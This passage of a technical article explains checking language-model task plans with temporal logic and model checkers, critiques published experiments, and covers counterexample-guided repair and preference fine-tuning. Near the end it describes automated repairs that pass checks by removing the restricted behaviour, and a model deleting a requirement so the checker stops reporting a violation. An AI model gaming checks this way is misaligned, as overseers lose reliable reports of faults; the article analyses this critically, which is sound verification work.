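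The extra negation may be a misprint that never reached the model checker. The paper doesn't explain the formula in words or print the input file for it. If the checker used the printed version, any plan that could stop at a sign with the road clear failed and was left out of the fine-tuning data. The reported improvement doesn't show which version was used, because fine-tuning could have raised the pass rate for either.

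The paper also states that this experiment used its outdoor driving system, but the only sensing function it lists for that system detects pedestrians. If the model had no stop signs, every plan would have passed the printed requirement vacuously.

An engineer can catch this kind of mistake by evaluating the formula on a few short runs for which the correct verdict is obvious. For example, a run in which a robot meets a stop sign on an empty road and stops should pass, but it fails the printed formula.

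### Consistency and realizability

Requirements that look reasonable individually can conflict. A set of requirements is consistent if at least one run satisfies all of them. To test this with NuSMV, an engineer can build a model that permits every run and check the claim that no run satisfies the whole set. Any counterexample is a run that satisfies every requirement, which shows that the set is consistent.

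A consistent set of requirements may still be impossible to implement. For example, number 4 from 2023 requires an eventual stop at a stop sign. It is consistent with the 2024 stop-sign requirement as printed, because a run with no stop signs satisfies both. But if a sign stays in view and the road stays clear, number 4 repeatedly requires another stop, while the 2024 requirement forbids stopping at any step after the first.

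A set of requirements is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Rozier and Vardi call testing for realizability a stronger sanity check than looking for vacuity in the requirements alone.

The 15 driving requirements are not realizable in an unrestricted environment. Suppose the light stays green, a car is always coming from the left, and a pedestrian is always in front. Number 9 forbids both turns, number 14 forbids going straight, and number 6 requires one of the four actions, so the car has to stop. But number 10 requires it to eventually do something else. These four requirements conflict, although any three are compatible. Without number 6, for example, the controller could output nothing, which counts as "not stop" even though the car does not move.

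Raman and Kress-Gazit (2013), in *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, describe a way to find such a group. Their procedure removes one requirement at a time and tests the rest. If the rest are still unrealizable, it leaves that requirement out; otherwise it puts it back. The requirements that remain after it has tried them all form the conflict. The paper also distinguishes deadlock, in which the robot has no permitted move, from livelock, in which it keeps moving through states without reaching its goals. The blocked junction is a livelock because the car is always allowed to stop but can never do anything else. A companion paper, *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2013), covers how to explain such results to users.

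Timing can also make a requirement impossible to meet in practice. In the NuSMV files from 2023, the current observation determines the next action. Requirement 5 forbids a right turn in the same step that a car appears from the left. If a car can appear at any step, the controller cannot react in time, and only a controller that never turns right is certain to pass. The three driving requirements from 2024 avoid this by using the next-step operator X.

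### Fairness assumptions

The blocked junction is unrealistic because traffic eventually clears. A fairness assumption rules out such cases by requiring some condition to hold infinitely often (written G F). If a light can stay red forever, even controller A fails F go. Controller A passes (G F green) → F go, which requires it to move off only if the light is green infinitely often.

When a controller waits for several conditions to hold at the same moment, the assumption has to cover them jointly. To turn right, a car needs a gap in the traffic and no pedestrian, so the correct assumption is G F(¬car from left ∧ ¬pedestrian at right). Assuming G F ¬car from left and G F ¬pedestrian at right separately is not enough, because cars and pedestrians could take turns blocking the way.

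Yang and colleagues (2023) state no fairness assumption. In the file they print for the fine-tuned right-turn controller, a car may come from the left at every step. If that happens, the controller stops forever, and if the light is green it fails requirement 10. They report that this controller passed all 15 requirements, so presumably their environment model excluded such runs or they used an assumption they did not print. Another of their files contains the sample requirement G F turn left, which fails if the left-turn light never turns green.

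With a fairness assumption, two requirements can replace much of the list for a right turn:

- G(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → X ¬turn right)
- G F(¬car from left ∧ ¬pedestrian at right) → F turn right

The stationary car fails the second in any scene where the way is clear again and again, with or without a traffic light. So does a car that goes straight when its task was to turn right. Numbers 7, 10 and 13 would not detect this error because they accept any action other than stopping.

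Choosing assumptions depends partly on judgement about the world. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* automates some of this work when the environment can keep a robot from reaching its goals. Its framework proposes restrictions on the environment's assumed behaviour and on the robot, and shows them to the user in a readable form.

If an assumption is too strong, the requirement can again pass vacuously. At a roundabout, (G F green) → F go holds for every controller, because there is no green light. A robot can also make an assumption false by its own actions. For example, if it must deliver a parcel provided that the doorway is free infinitely often, it can pass by standing in the doorway forever.

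## Modelling the environment and running the check

Assumptions about traffic can also go into the environment model. Leaving a change out of the model amounts to assuming that it never happens.

### Building the model

In 2023, Yang and colleagues described a procedure with three steps:

1. Create one state for every subset of the propositions, so that n propositions give 2ⁿ states.
2. Take every ordered pair of states, and add a transition if the real system can change from the first to the second.
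3. Delete any state that has no transitions in or out.

The simple traffic light makes only three of the 64 possible changes between its eight states, so the deletion leaves three states.

The paper also describes a permissive model, which keeps every state and connects every pair. This model cannot omit a change, but the authors warn that it makes checking much more expensive. Its size depends only on the number of propositions, as these examples from the Austin group's work show:

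| Propositions | States | Possible transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | outdoor robot, 2024 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | indoor robot and robot dog, 2024 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | traffic light, 2023 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | full driving vocabulary, 2023 |

The transition counts include those from a state to itself.

Nobody could judge a million changes one by one, and the printed driving models are far smaller. There is one for each scene, based on expert knowledge or a manual, and the authors then combine them. The junction with a traffic light, as Yang and colleagues draw it, has five states and uses five conditions:

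- the light is green;
- the light is green, and there is an oncoming car or a pedestrian on the left;
- the light is green, and there is a pedestrian on the right;
- the light is not green;
- the light is not green, and a car is coming from the left.

Each label lists every true proposition, and no label includes both a green light and a car from the left. The model therefore covers only cases where drivers on the other road obey their red light.

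That assumption can change the result of the check. Suppose a controller turns right whenever the light is green and no pedestrian is on the right, without checking for cars from the left. It meets the requirement not to turn right in front of a car from the left in the five-state model, but fails it in the permissive model, where a car can come from the left on green. The failure is a false alarm only if other drivers never run red lights.

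Extra transitions can only add runs, so a controller that passes in the permissive model also passes in every pruned version of it. But the permissive model produces false alarms, especially for progress requirements, because it allows the light to stay red forever.

A wrong transition is worse than an extra one, because it can hide a fault. The reversed traffic light in the 2023 paper, which is also in the 2024 conference version, is an example. Suppose a controller waits for yellow and outputs "go" one step later. It passes G(go → green) because green follows yellow in the printed model. At a light that follows the stated order, red follows yellow, so the controller would output "go" on red.

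The 2022 paper deals with unrealistic traffic in another way. In their printed input file, Yang and colleagues let the cars and the light change freely and put their assumptions into the requirement, which then has the form "if the traffic behaves like this, the pedestrian reaches the other side". They assume that:

- the road is free of approaching cars infinitely often;
- every approaching car eventually passes;
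- no car is approaching once the cars have passed;
- no car comes onto the crossing while the pedestrians' light is green.

A reader can see and dispute each of these assumptions, whereas a missing arrow in a diagram is easy to overlook. The file also contains two stronger assumptions that are commented out and so have no effect. One is that if a pedestrian has just looked both ways and no car is coming, none will come for a short while. People rely on something like this whenever they cross a road without a light.

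For their robot programs in 2024, Yang and colleagues used the permissive model throughout. They could afford to because the vocabularies were so small.

### When a pass carries over to the real system

The 2023 paper includes a theorem about what a pass means outside the model. M is the environment model, C the controller, S the real system and Φ the requirement. G(C, S) stands for the sequences of propositions and actions recorded when C runs in S, each at most N steps long. If M captures "complete information" about S, then

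M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ ⟹ G(C, S) ⊨ Φ

If the product of the model and the controller meets the requirement, every recorded run meets it too. Yang and colleagues call information complete if it contains every transition (σ, ¬σ) that the system allows, where σ is a single proposition or action.

Taken literally, this definition is too weak, because it covers changes to only one proposition at a time. For example, a model with the propositions "green" and "car from left" might have three states: green and clear, red and clear, and red with a car. It permits changes in both directions between the first two states and between the last two, so each proposition can switch on and off. But at the real junction, the light can also turn red at the moment a car arrives, and the model doesn't permit that change.

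Suppose a controller sees green and turns right one step later. In the model, green is always followed by a clear road, so the controller never turns in front of a car and passes the check. At the real junction, it can still turn in front of a car, even though the model has complete information as defined.

The theorem requires a stronger condition, that the model contains every combination of propositions in which a run can start and every possible change from one whole combination to another. The procedure for building the model already works with whole combinations, and the permissive model meets the stronger condition automatically.

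Even then, the theorem holds only for safety requirements. Controller A meets F go with the simple light, but a recording that stops at red contains no "go". Under the printed proof, this unfinished recording would wrongly count as a counterexample in the model.

Completeness also depends on how often the controller reads its sensors. A step in the model is the time between two readings. A controller that reads the light every ten seconds may miss a short yellow and see green followed by red. The model then needs a transition from green to red, even though the light never changes directly from one to the other. The theorem also assumes that the sensors are right and that every action succeeds. A later section examines these assumptions.

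Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether an environment model is complete by running controllers in the real system or a simulator. If a recording shows a change that the model lacks, the model is incomplete. No number of recordings can prove that the model is complete, and the changes most likely to be missing are the rare ones, such as a driver running a red light.

### The right turn and its counterexample

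The 2023 paper checks controllers in a product automaton whose environment does not respond to actions. A car that has turned right still faces the same junction, although the paper says that the product describes how the controller's actions change the environment. The environment in the 2022 model did respond to actions, and a pedestrian who stepped in front of a car could end up in a state with no way out.

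Llama 2's original plan for "turn right at the traffic light" became this controller:

| State | Reading | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | any | observe traffic light | q1 |
| q1 | green | go straight | q2 |
| q1 | not green | none | q1 |
| q2 | any | observe car from left | q3 |
| q3 | no car from left | check pedestrian at right | q4 |
| q3 | car from left | none | q3 |
| q4 | no pedestrian at right | turn right | q5 |
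| q4 | pedestrian at right | none | q4 |

The final state is q5. Six controller states and five environment states give 30 pairs. The checker found a violation of requirement 5, which forbids a right turn when a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. It returned the sequence (p₀, q₃), (p₄, q₄), (p₁, q₅), which starts in the middle of the task. With a green light and a clear road before that, the whole run looks like this:

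| Step | Light and traffic | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green, clear | q0 | observe traffic light |
| 1 | green, clear | q1 | go straight |
| 2 | green, clear | q2 | observe car from left |
| 3 | no car from left (p₀) | q3 | check pedestrian at right |
| 4 | not green, car from left (p₄) | q4 | turn right |
| 5 | p₁ | q5 | none |

At step 3 there is no car from the left, so the controller moves on to checking for pedestrians. The light then changes and a car arrives. In q4 the controller reads only the pedestrian proposition, so it turns. The product attaches this output to p₄, so the car has to be present in p₄. Adding "no car from left" to the condition in q4 would remove the fault.

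The fine-tuned controller observes the light, checks for cars and pedestrians together, and turns right in the third state only if there is no car from the left and no pedestrian on the right. But it never waits for green, and none of the 15 requirements forbids turning right on red when the way is clear.

Yang and colleagues report that this controller passes all 15 requirements, but the automaton they draw cannot do so if the light keeps changing. After the turn, the controller stays in GLM2FSA's final state and does nothing forever. Under requirement 8, it must stop at some point after every moment without a green light, and under requirement 10, it must do something other than stop after every green. If doing nothing counts as stopping, the controller fails requirement 10, and if it doesn't, the controller fails requirement 8. The reported result must therefore come from a different machine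 or from a model in which the light eventually stops changing. The conflict arises because the task ends but the requirements cover endless runs.

### Timing

Unlike the product automaton, the NuSMV file for the fine-tuned right turn delays each action by one step. The delay comes from its main rule, which Yang and colleagues print unchanged in the published supplement:

`!car_from_left & !pedestrian_at_right : next(action) = turn_right;`

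According to the NuSMV manual, `next` shifts everything inside its brackets to the next state. Here the brackets contain only the action, so the readings still come from the current step. A second rule makes the next action "stop" if there is a car from the left or a pedestrian on the right.

The file declares nine true-or-false variables for lights, signs and traffic, but gives no rules for how they change. According to a University of Edinburgh handout on nuXmv, a related checker, such variables evolve without constraint, which makes them suitable for modelling inputs. The environment is therefore permissive, with 2⁹ = 512 combinations of values. Combining these with the four possible actions gives 2,048 states.

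One of the two requirements printed with the file is G(pedestrian at right → ¬turn right). Two steps are enough to violate it:

| Step | Car from left | Pedestrian at right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | stop |
| 1 | no | yes | turn right |

This run comes from working through the listing by hand, and the paper does not report it. If a car appears from the left at step 1, the controller violates the other printed requirement in the same way. The improved controller therefore fails both requirements in the file as printed, although the paper says it passes.

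The printed listing is incomplete, since it lacks the main module that NuSMV needs, and the missing part might restrict the traffic. But only an extreme restriction would make requirement 5 hold. The car turns one step after every clear reading, so a clear road would always have to be still clear at the next step. This means that once the road was clear, no car from the left or pedestrian on the right could ever appear again.

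A better solution is to match the requirement to the file's timing with the next-step operator X, which gives G(pedestrian at right → X ¬turn right). The fine-tuned controller passes this for any traffic, because the second rule makes it stop one step after every reading that includes a pedestrian.

Alternatively, the file can match the original requirement. In 2022, Yang and colleagues put `next` around the readings as well as the actions, for example in this rule for crossing the road:

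`next(!env.car_come | env.car_pass) : next(act.cross & state=3)`

Both sides then refer to the same step, as in the product. The fine-tuned right-turn controller, written in this style, would pass the requirement without X but fail the version with X, because a pedestrian can leave and the car can safely turn at the next step.

| Timing of the action | G(pedestrian → ¬turn right) | G(pedestrian → X ¬turn right) |
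|---|---|---|
| Same step as the reading | pass | fail |
| One step after the reading | fail | pass |

A mismatch between formula and timing can also hide a fault. The run that exposed the fault in Llama 2's original controller satisfies G(car from left → X ¬turn right), because the car appears in the same step as the turn and no turn follows. An engineer who used this formula with same-step timing would not find the fault from that run.

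Even a matching requirement with X permits a turn in front of someone who arrives after the last reading. How much this matters depends on how long a step lasts. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and about 28 metres in two seconds. The steps in Llama 2's plans are whole activities, such as checking for pedestrians, and the paper doesn't give their duration.

Among the 2024 requirements, only the rule for the indoor robot does not use the "next" operator, X. Yang and colleagues write it as G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask), which means that the robot may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room.

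Under the paper's definitions, no plan that can ask a question passes this formula, because the permissive model lets the backpack disappear between the check and the question, even if the plan checks for both just before asking. The paper nevertheless reports that one of its two plans for fetching a backpack passes. Either the printed formula is missing an X, or the check used a different model. With the X added, a plan that checks for both immediately before every question passes.

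### Joining safe plans

A robot may carry out several plans in a row, such as driving straight, turning left and driving straight again. Ten plans can form 10⁵ = 100,000 different sequences of five, and checking each one would take far more work than checking the ten plans. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that is meant to make the extra checks unnecessary. It covers safety requirements and, for two plans, has two conditions:

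1. Each plan meets the requirement on its own.
2. Take any finite run that has not violated the requirement, and extend it with the labels on either side of the link between the plans. The extended run must not violate the requirement either.

The theorem concludes that the joined plan meets the requirement.

This is false for some safety requirements. Suppose a robot dog may signal at most once, which in LTL is G(signal → X G ¬signal). It carries out two plans, each of which signals once in the middle:

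| Step | Plan | Output | Signals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | none | 0 |
| 2 | first | signal | 1 |
| 3 | first | none | 1 |
| 4 | second | none | 1 |
| 5 | second | signal | 2 |
| 6 | second | none | 2 |

The joined plan signals twice even though both conditions hold. The first condition holds because each plan signals only once. The second holds because the link joins step 3 to step 4, and neither contains a signal. Adding these two steps to a run with at most one signal therefore leaves it with at most one.

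The proof shows that there is no violation up to and including the link, and none in the rest of the second plan. Its last step, that there is therefore none in the whole run, is mistaken because a violation can consist of one event from each plan, as it does here with the two signals.

The theorem does hold for the requirements in the 2024 experiments. Six of the seven have the form G(α → X ¬action), where α describes a single moment. To find a violation, it is enough to look at each pair of neighbouring steps. In a joined run, there are three places where such a pair can be:

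- Inside the first plan, no pair violates the requirement, because that plan passed.
- Inside the second plan, the same is true. The check started that plan in every environment state, so it covers whatever situation the first plan leaves behind.
- At the link, the second condition rules out a violation.

The remaining requirement, about asking for help, applies to each step separately. Joining plans creates no new steps, so it cannot introduce a violation of this requirement.

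The second condition is also easy to meet in these experiments. Exe2FSA, the algorithm that converts the robot programs, gives every automaton a first state with no action. The forbidden action therefore can't occur immediately after the link. A program that begins by driving without looking still fails its own check if a pedestrian is present in that first state.

Progress requirements must be treated separately. If the first plan waits forever for a pedestrian to leave, the second plan never starts, even if it would always reach its goal once started.

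If a safety requirement depends on earlier events, an engineer can check the joined plan as a whole, or check each plan separately from every relevant history. For "signal at most once", the relevant histories are that the robot has not signalled and that it has signalled once. A plan that can signal fails the check if the robot has already signalled, so it is safe only where no earlier plan could have signalled.

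## Correcting the automaton through prompts

A counterexample shows one way in which a plan can fail. A person or a program can describe that run to the language model and ask for a better plan. The loop has six steps:

1. Check the automaton against every requirement.
2. If a requirement fails, translate the counterexample into words.
3. Put the plan, the requirement and the description into a new prompt.
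4. Build a new automaton from the answer.
5. Check every requirement again, including those that the previous version met.
6. Stop when everything passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

For controller B from the traffic-light example, the checker returns (red, q1), (green, q1), (yellow, q2). In words, this is "The light turned green and you moved to step 2. The light then turned yellow, and you went." A short program can write such a description because it has a record of which step each state came from. Language models have been less reliable at this. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 34 papers, describes preliminary experiments in which Moreira and Campos had GPT-4o and a smaller model explain NuSMV counterexamples. A considerable number of the explanations were wrong. Newer models may do better, but a wrong explanation misdirects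 the repair.

### Crossing the road in three checks

Yang and colleagues first went through this loop in 2022, with GPT-3's plan for crossing at a traffic light. The requirement was:

traffic light ∧ G F(green ∧ ¬car coming) → F goal

If the pedestrian is at a traffic light, and infinitely often the light is green while no car is coming, the pedestrian must eventually reach the other side. This is a progress requirement, but it also catches dangerous crossings, because a pedestrian who crosses on red or in front of a car enters p₅, a dead-end state in the environment model, and never reaches the other side.

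| Check | Environment states in the counterexample | Cause | Step changed by the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₀, p₀, … | the plan never approaches the crossing | 1. Approach the pedestrian crossing. |
| 2 | p₀, p₁, p₃, p₅, p₅, … | the light turns red while the pedestrian waits for cars | 4. Cross the road if no cars are coming and the traffic light is green. |
| 3 | none | | |

A person read both counterexamples, worked out the causes and wrote the new prompts. The first counterexample showed only that the environment stayed in p₀ while "approach pedestrian crossing" and "goal" remained false. The person had to infer that leaving p₀ required the missing action, and then asked GPT-3 to refine the steps with that action.

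GPT-3 replaced "Locate the traffic light" with "Approach the pedestrian crossing" instead of adding a step. The check could not detect the loss because neither the requirement nor the environment model depends on the old step. The change is harmless here, since a pedestrian who waits for green has to find the light anyway, but it shows that a new prompt can change more than the engineer asked for.

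The second counterexample exposed a real danger that Yang and colleagues say a person could also easily have missed. The new prompt told GPT-3 to make sure that the pedestrian crosses only when the light is green and no cars are coming. The revised plan passed the third check. It would now pass even without step 2, waiting for green, because under GLM2FSA's rules the automaton waits in step 4 until both conditions hold.

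Each prompt contained the correction, so GPT-3 only had to put it in the right place. The counterexamples helped a person find two faults, but the case doesn't show that GPT-3 could have used them to find the corrections itself.

The plan for restarting a modem and router also took three checks. The environment model came from the internet provider's instructions, which include waiting periods, but the plan had none. After the first counterexample, the person asked GPT-3 to add "wait two minutes" after plugging in the modem. The second check failed because the plan lacked the same wait after turning on the router. The first check could not find this fault because the run had got stuck at the modem. The third check passed.

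### Expanding steps and pruning them

The 2022 paper also describes a variant that needs no human input. If the check fails, GLM2FSA prompts the language model for substeps, builds a more detailed automaton and checks again. It adds one layer of substeps each time until the automaton meets every requirement or reaches a maximum depth. If the automaton still fails at the maximum depth, Yang and colleagues consider the task impossible to represent as an automaton. That conclusion is too strong, because the language model may have failed to write a good plan.

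Expansion produces many unnecessary states, so a second procedure prunes them:

1. Start with the deepest layer and replace one group of substeps with its parent step.
2. Run the model checker again.
3. If every requirement still passes, keep the shorter version. Otherwise, restore the substeps.
4. Repeat for every other group, layer by layer.

Yang and colleagues tried using prompts to correct GPT-3's plan for crossing a road without lights. Their environment model tests whether the pedestrian looks left and right. The first plan said "look both ways" and failed, presumably because the environment model listed the two looks separately. The substeps included "look to the left" and "look to the right", but they also introduced a new fault, in which the pedestrian checked for cars again after crossing and might cross a second time. Pruning removed this fault, and the shorter automaton passed.

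This variant does not use the content of the counterexample. GPT-3 receives the same request for substeps whatever went wrong, and is not told that the plan failed. The verdict only determines when to stop expanding and which substeps to keep. Asking for substeps can help when a plan lacks detail, but it does not direct GPT-3 to a specific fault, such as failing to account for a light that changes back to red.

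Pruning also removes useful steps that the requirements don't cover. For example, if GPT-3 adds the substep "look again halfway across" and no requirement depends on it, the procedure deletes it, even though a careful pedestrian would keep it.

### Repairing from traces automatically

In later systems, a program passes the counterexample to the language model. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used o3-mini to plan a formal model from an English description and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write it. The user states each property and whether it should hold, and the model checker PAT tests the properties.

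One of their examples is a car that must not drive without its owner inside. PAT found a run in which the owner gets in, starts the engine and gets out, after which the car drives off. The repair program then does three things:

- It ranks the actions in the run, giving priority to those that come late or occur often. Here, "start driving" comes last.
- It adds advice that depends on the requirement. For a safety requirement, the advice is to tighten the condition on an action, for example by checking that the owner is in the car. For a progress requirement, it is to loosen a condition.
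- It asks Claude to edit the existing model without planning it again.

The loop allows at most five repairs. If the model still fails, the user receives the latest version and its counterexample. Zuo and colleagues tested 40 systems with 133 requirements in total. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Repair rounds | Systems that met all their requirements | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
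| 0 | 30 | 107 |
| 1 | 31 | 116 |
| 2 | 35 | 127 |
| 5 | 40 | 133 |

After the first round, the systems met nine more requirements, but only one more system met all of its requirements, so most of the faulty systems needed several rounds. The final score of 100 percent is based on few requirements, about three per system.

Without the repair loop, 75 percent of the systems met all their requirements. Without the planning stage, 60 percent did, and without either, 47.5 percent did. The loop therefore added 25 percentage points with planning but only 12.5 without it, partly because a quarter of the unplanned models did not compile, so PAT could not check them. Since this comparison removes the whole loop, it cannot show how much the traces contributed. The extra attempts and the advice may have mattered as much.

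*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts checking earlier, while GPT-5.1 is still building the state machines. GPT-5.1 turns internet standards, such as the one for sending e-mail, into communicating state machines, which it can change only through 22 commands, such as "add state". A program checks every command before carrying it out. If a command adds a transition to a state that does not exist, for example, the program rejects it and GPT-5.1 tries again. Once the machines are complete, a fixed template translates them for the model checker TLC. If TLC finds a violation, GPT-5.1 receives the counterexample and the relevant text of the standard, up to three times.

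The test used 14 standards, each in its original form and in two versions with a planted fault. A run counted as correct if the original passed or if TLC found a violation in a faulty version.

| Configuration | Usable models | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 126 of 126 | 105 of 126 (83.3%) |
| No corrections after the first extraction | 39 of 42 | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| No checks on commands | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

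The command checks rejected only 1.2 percent of about 44,500 commands, but without them almost every model was unusable, since a single reference to a missing state can invalidate a whole model. The corrections after extraction mainly improved the meaning of the models. This improvement can't be attributed to the traces alone, because this configuration also switched off other repairs, such as those for badly connected states. Ding and colleagues also ran each reduced configuration only once per document.

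### Showing the fault or giving the answer

When the feedback is a counterexample, it shows one forbidden run, and the language model still has to find a change that rules out that run and others like it. The prompts in the road-crossing case also stated what to change.

Nguena Timo and colleagues tested several levels of help in repairing GPT-4o's transition tables. When a table was wrong, they used the correct machine to add one of three kinds of information to the prompt:

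| Information in the new prompt | 5 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions to add, remove and keep | 2 of 2 repaired | 9 of 9 repaired |
| Input sequences that expose the fault, with the correct outputs | 1 of 1 repaired | 0 of 7 repaired |
| One long checking sequence, with the correct outputs | 2 of 5 repaired | not tested |

A checking sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs distinguish the machine from every non-equivalent machine with the same number of states.

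With the list of transitions, GPT-4o only had to copy the answer, but two of the nine ten-state machines still needed more than one attempt. Nguena Timo and colleagues call this method unrealistic because anyone who has the correct machine doesn't need the repair. The prompt template they print also appears to swap two lists, so it asks GPT-4o to include the wrong transitions and omit the right ones. Given the perfect results, the program they ran probably had the lists in the correct places.

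The input sequences came with the correct outputs, but GPT-4o had to work out which transitions to change. It failed on all seven ten-state machines, even with up to 50 attempts allowed on each. The samples are small and GPT-4o dates from 2024, but deriving a correction was much less successful than copying one.

They also tried a repair method that does not prompt a language model. A program assembles candidate machines based on GPT-4o's usual mistakes. An expert then gives the correct outputs for selected inputs, and the program eliminates candidates until one remains. This repaired every faulty table, 15 with five states and 26 with ten, but one ten-state machine required 89 answers from the expert. In 12 of the 26 ten-state cases, the researchers also had to add transitions so that the candidates included the correct machine, which they could do only because they already knew the correct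 machine.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) separated the two kinds of information more directly. Small language models played 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls per game. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for another. Most of the gain came from the alternatives, which reveal part of the answer. With only the location and the value, the success rate was close to that with raw error messages. A model checker's counterexample resembles this weaker feedback because it shows where a run went wrong but not what the plan should have done.

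### Traces compared with a bare failure

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) provides stronger evidence for using counterexamples. A language model answered questions about what a machine must do, and the Z3 solver looked for a state that contradicted each answer. The prompts differed only in the feedback they included.

| Feedback on a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
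|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general rejection | 58.5% |
| The violated requirement | 80.0% |
| The violated requirement and a counterexample | 98.5% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong made little difference. Naming the violated requirement helped a lot, and including the counterexample added another 18.5 percentage points. But these counterexamples were single states rather than runs. Such a state may also show what the machine does instead of meeting the requirement, which would nearly reveal the answer.

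Results from programming are more mixed. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a language model wrote regular expressions, which, like finite automata, describe sets of strings. Showing the model strings that its expression wrongly accepted or rejected worked substantially better than telling it how many tests had failed, and took no more attempts on average.

Repair also depends on the quality of the counterexample and on the model being prompted. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) reports a test on 118 programs that had failed verification, in which only the counterexample changed while the program and error message stayed the same. Better counterexamples increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's repair rate from 31.4 to 39.0 percent, but Qwen3-Coder's rose only from 13.6 to 15.3 percent.

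*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding counterexamples to a written diagnosis of faulty code. The diagnosis alone did better in nine of twelve settings. However, the counterexamples were given as code for generating test inputs, and many reviews contained none. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a clearly described run would help, but it supports translating the checker's output into words that point to the faulty step.

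A repair prompt is also useful only if it works better than starting afresh. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports that small code models did worse when shown their failed program than when they tried again without it. Adding facts from running the program made up for this loss. Stechly and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 kept most of its improvement when it tried again without feedback. A fair test would therefore compare the loop with fresh attempts that use the same number of language-model calls. None of these experiments used a model checker's traces to repair a task plan, so they are only indirect evidence about the loop.

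### Failed repairs and their signs

A repair may fit only the run in the prompt, and this can go unnoticed. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, only 16.7 percent of the regular expressions passed the hidden tests at the first attempt, and all of them passed by the end. But 7 of the 30 failed when the researchers added harder variants of the tests. A model checker is more likely to catch such a repair, because it searches every run again after each change. If the repair was too narrow, the checker returns another counterexample similar to the last one, as with the router after the modem. It then makes sense to describe the general fault in the prompt ("wait after switching on any device") instead of another single run.

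A repair can also break a requirement that passed before. For example, if a car turns right in front of a pedestrian, a tighter condition on the turn fixes the fault but may leave the car waiting forever. Loosening the condition may then bring the fault back. Nguena Timo and colleagues observed that GPT-4o could return to machines it had already produced. An engineer can detect such cycles by storing every version with its verdicts. If two requirements keep failing alternately, they may conflict. No prompt can resolve a conflict, so the engineer should test whether the requirements are realizable before running more rounds.

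A repaired model can meet a safety requirement simply because the repair removed the behaviour that the requirement restricts. PAT-Agent's advice to tighten conditions makes such repairs more likely. Zuo and colleagues list three example requirements for their car: it must not deadlock, the key must not end up locked inside, and the car must not drive without its owner. If a repair removed "start driving" altogether, all three would still hold, as long as some other action was always possible. Signs of such a repair are missing actions, a smaller automaton and new vacuous passes. PAT can also test whether a state is reachable, so a user could add the requirement that the car can reach the state "driving". In NuSMV, the user could check G ¬driving, which should fail if the car can reach that state.

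Sometimes a correct automaton fails the check because the requirement is wrong. When Ding and colleagues processed the e-mail standard, GPT-5.1 wrote a requirement that the client and server must finish at the same moment. This is impossible when messages take time to arrive, and TLC returned a run in which one side had finished while the last message was still on its way. GPT-5.1 removed the requirement and kept the behaviour, which the standard allows. Removing a correct requirement would be dangerous, because the checker would stop reporting the violation while the error stayed in the automaton. A person should therefore review every requirement that a repair weakens or deletes.

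If the loop can change only the automaton, a wrong requirement will make it damage a correct plan. The 2024 stop-sign requirement, as printed, has an extra negation, so a successful repair would make the robot drive past the sign when the road is clear. A counterexample that shows sensible behaviour is a warning that the requirement may be wrong.

The source text can also be wrong. RFC2TLA+ gives GPT-5.1 a command that reports a suspected error in the standard and ends the repairs early, but this did not always prevent wasted effort. A deadlock planted in the standard for setting up internet calls raised average token use from 29.4 million to 75.6 million, as the system kept trying to repair its model of the faulty document. TLC still found the deadlock in all three runs.

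## Fine-tuning the language model on the checker's verdicts

Re-prompting repairs one plan but leaves the language model unchanged, so the same fault can return in the next task. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to improve its first drafts. The Austin group has used the checker's verdicts for this in three ways: to rank pairs of answers (2023), to train the model to copy programs that pass (2024), and to train a small network to predict when a language model's judgement agrees with the checker (2025).

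### Ranking answers by the requirements they meet

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with a procedure they call direct preference optimization via automated feedback (DPO-AF):

1. Sample m answers to each of N tasks, such as "turn right at the traffic light".
2. Turn each answer into a controller with GLM2FSA and check it against the 15 driving requirements.
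3. Compare every two answers to the same task. The answer that meets more requirements becomes the preferred one, y_w, and the other becomes the rejected one, y_l.
4. Fine-tune the model on the triples (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt.

Ten answers to one task form 45 pairs, so 20 such tasks give at most 900 pairs. Ties lower the number. If five of the ten answers meet 9 requirements and the other five meet 12, only 25 of the 45 pairs have a winner. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs but do not give the number of tasks or the number of answers per task. With ten answers per task, they would have needed at least 67 tasks.

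The fine-tuning algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for preferences collected from people. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio gap. It grows when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how quickly the loss falls as the gap grows. Yang and colleagues do not print their value; 0.1 is a common choice and gives these losses:

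| Log-ratio gap | β × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 |

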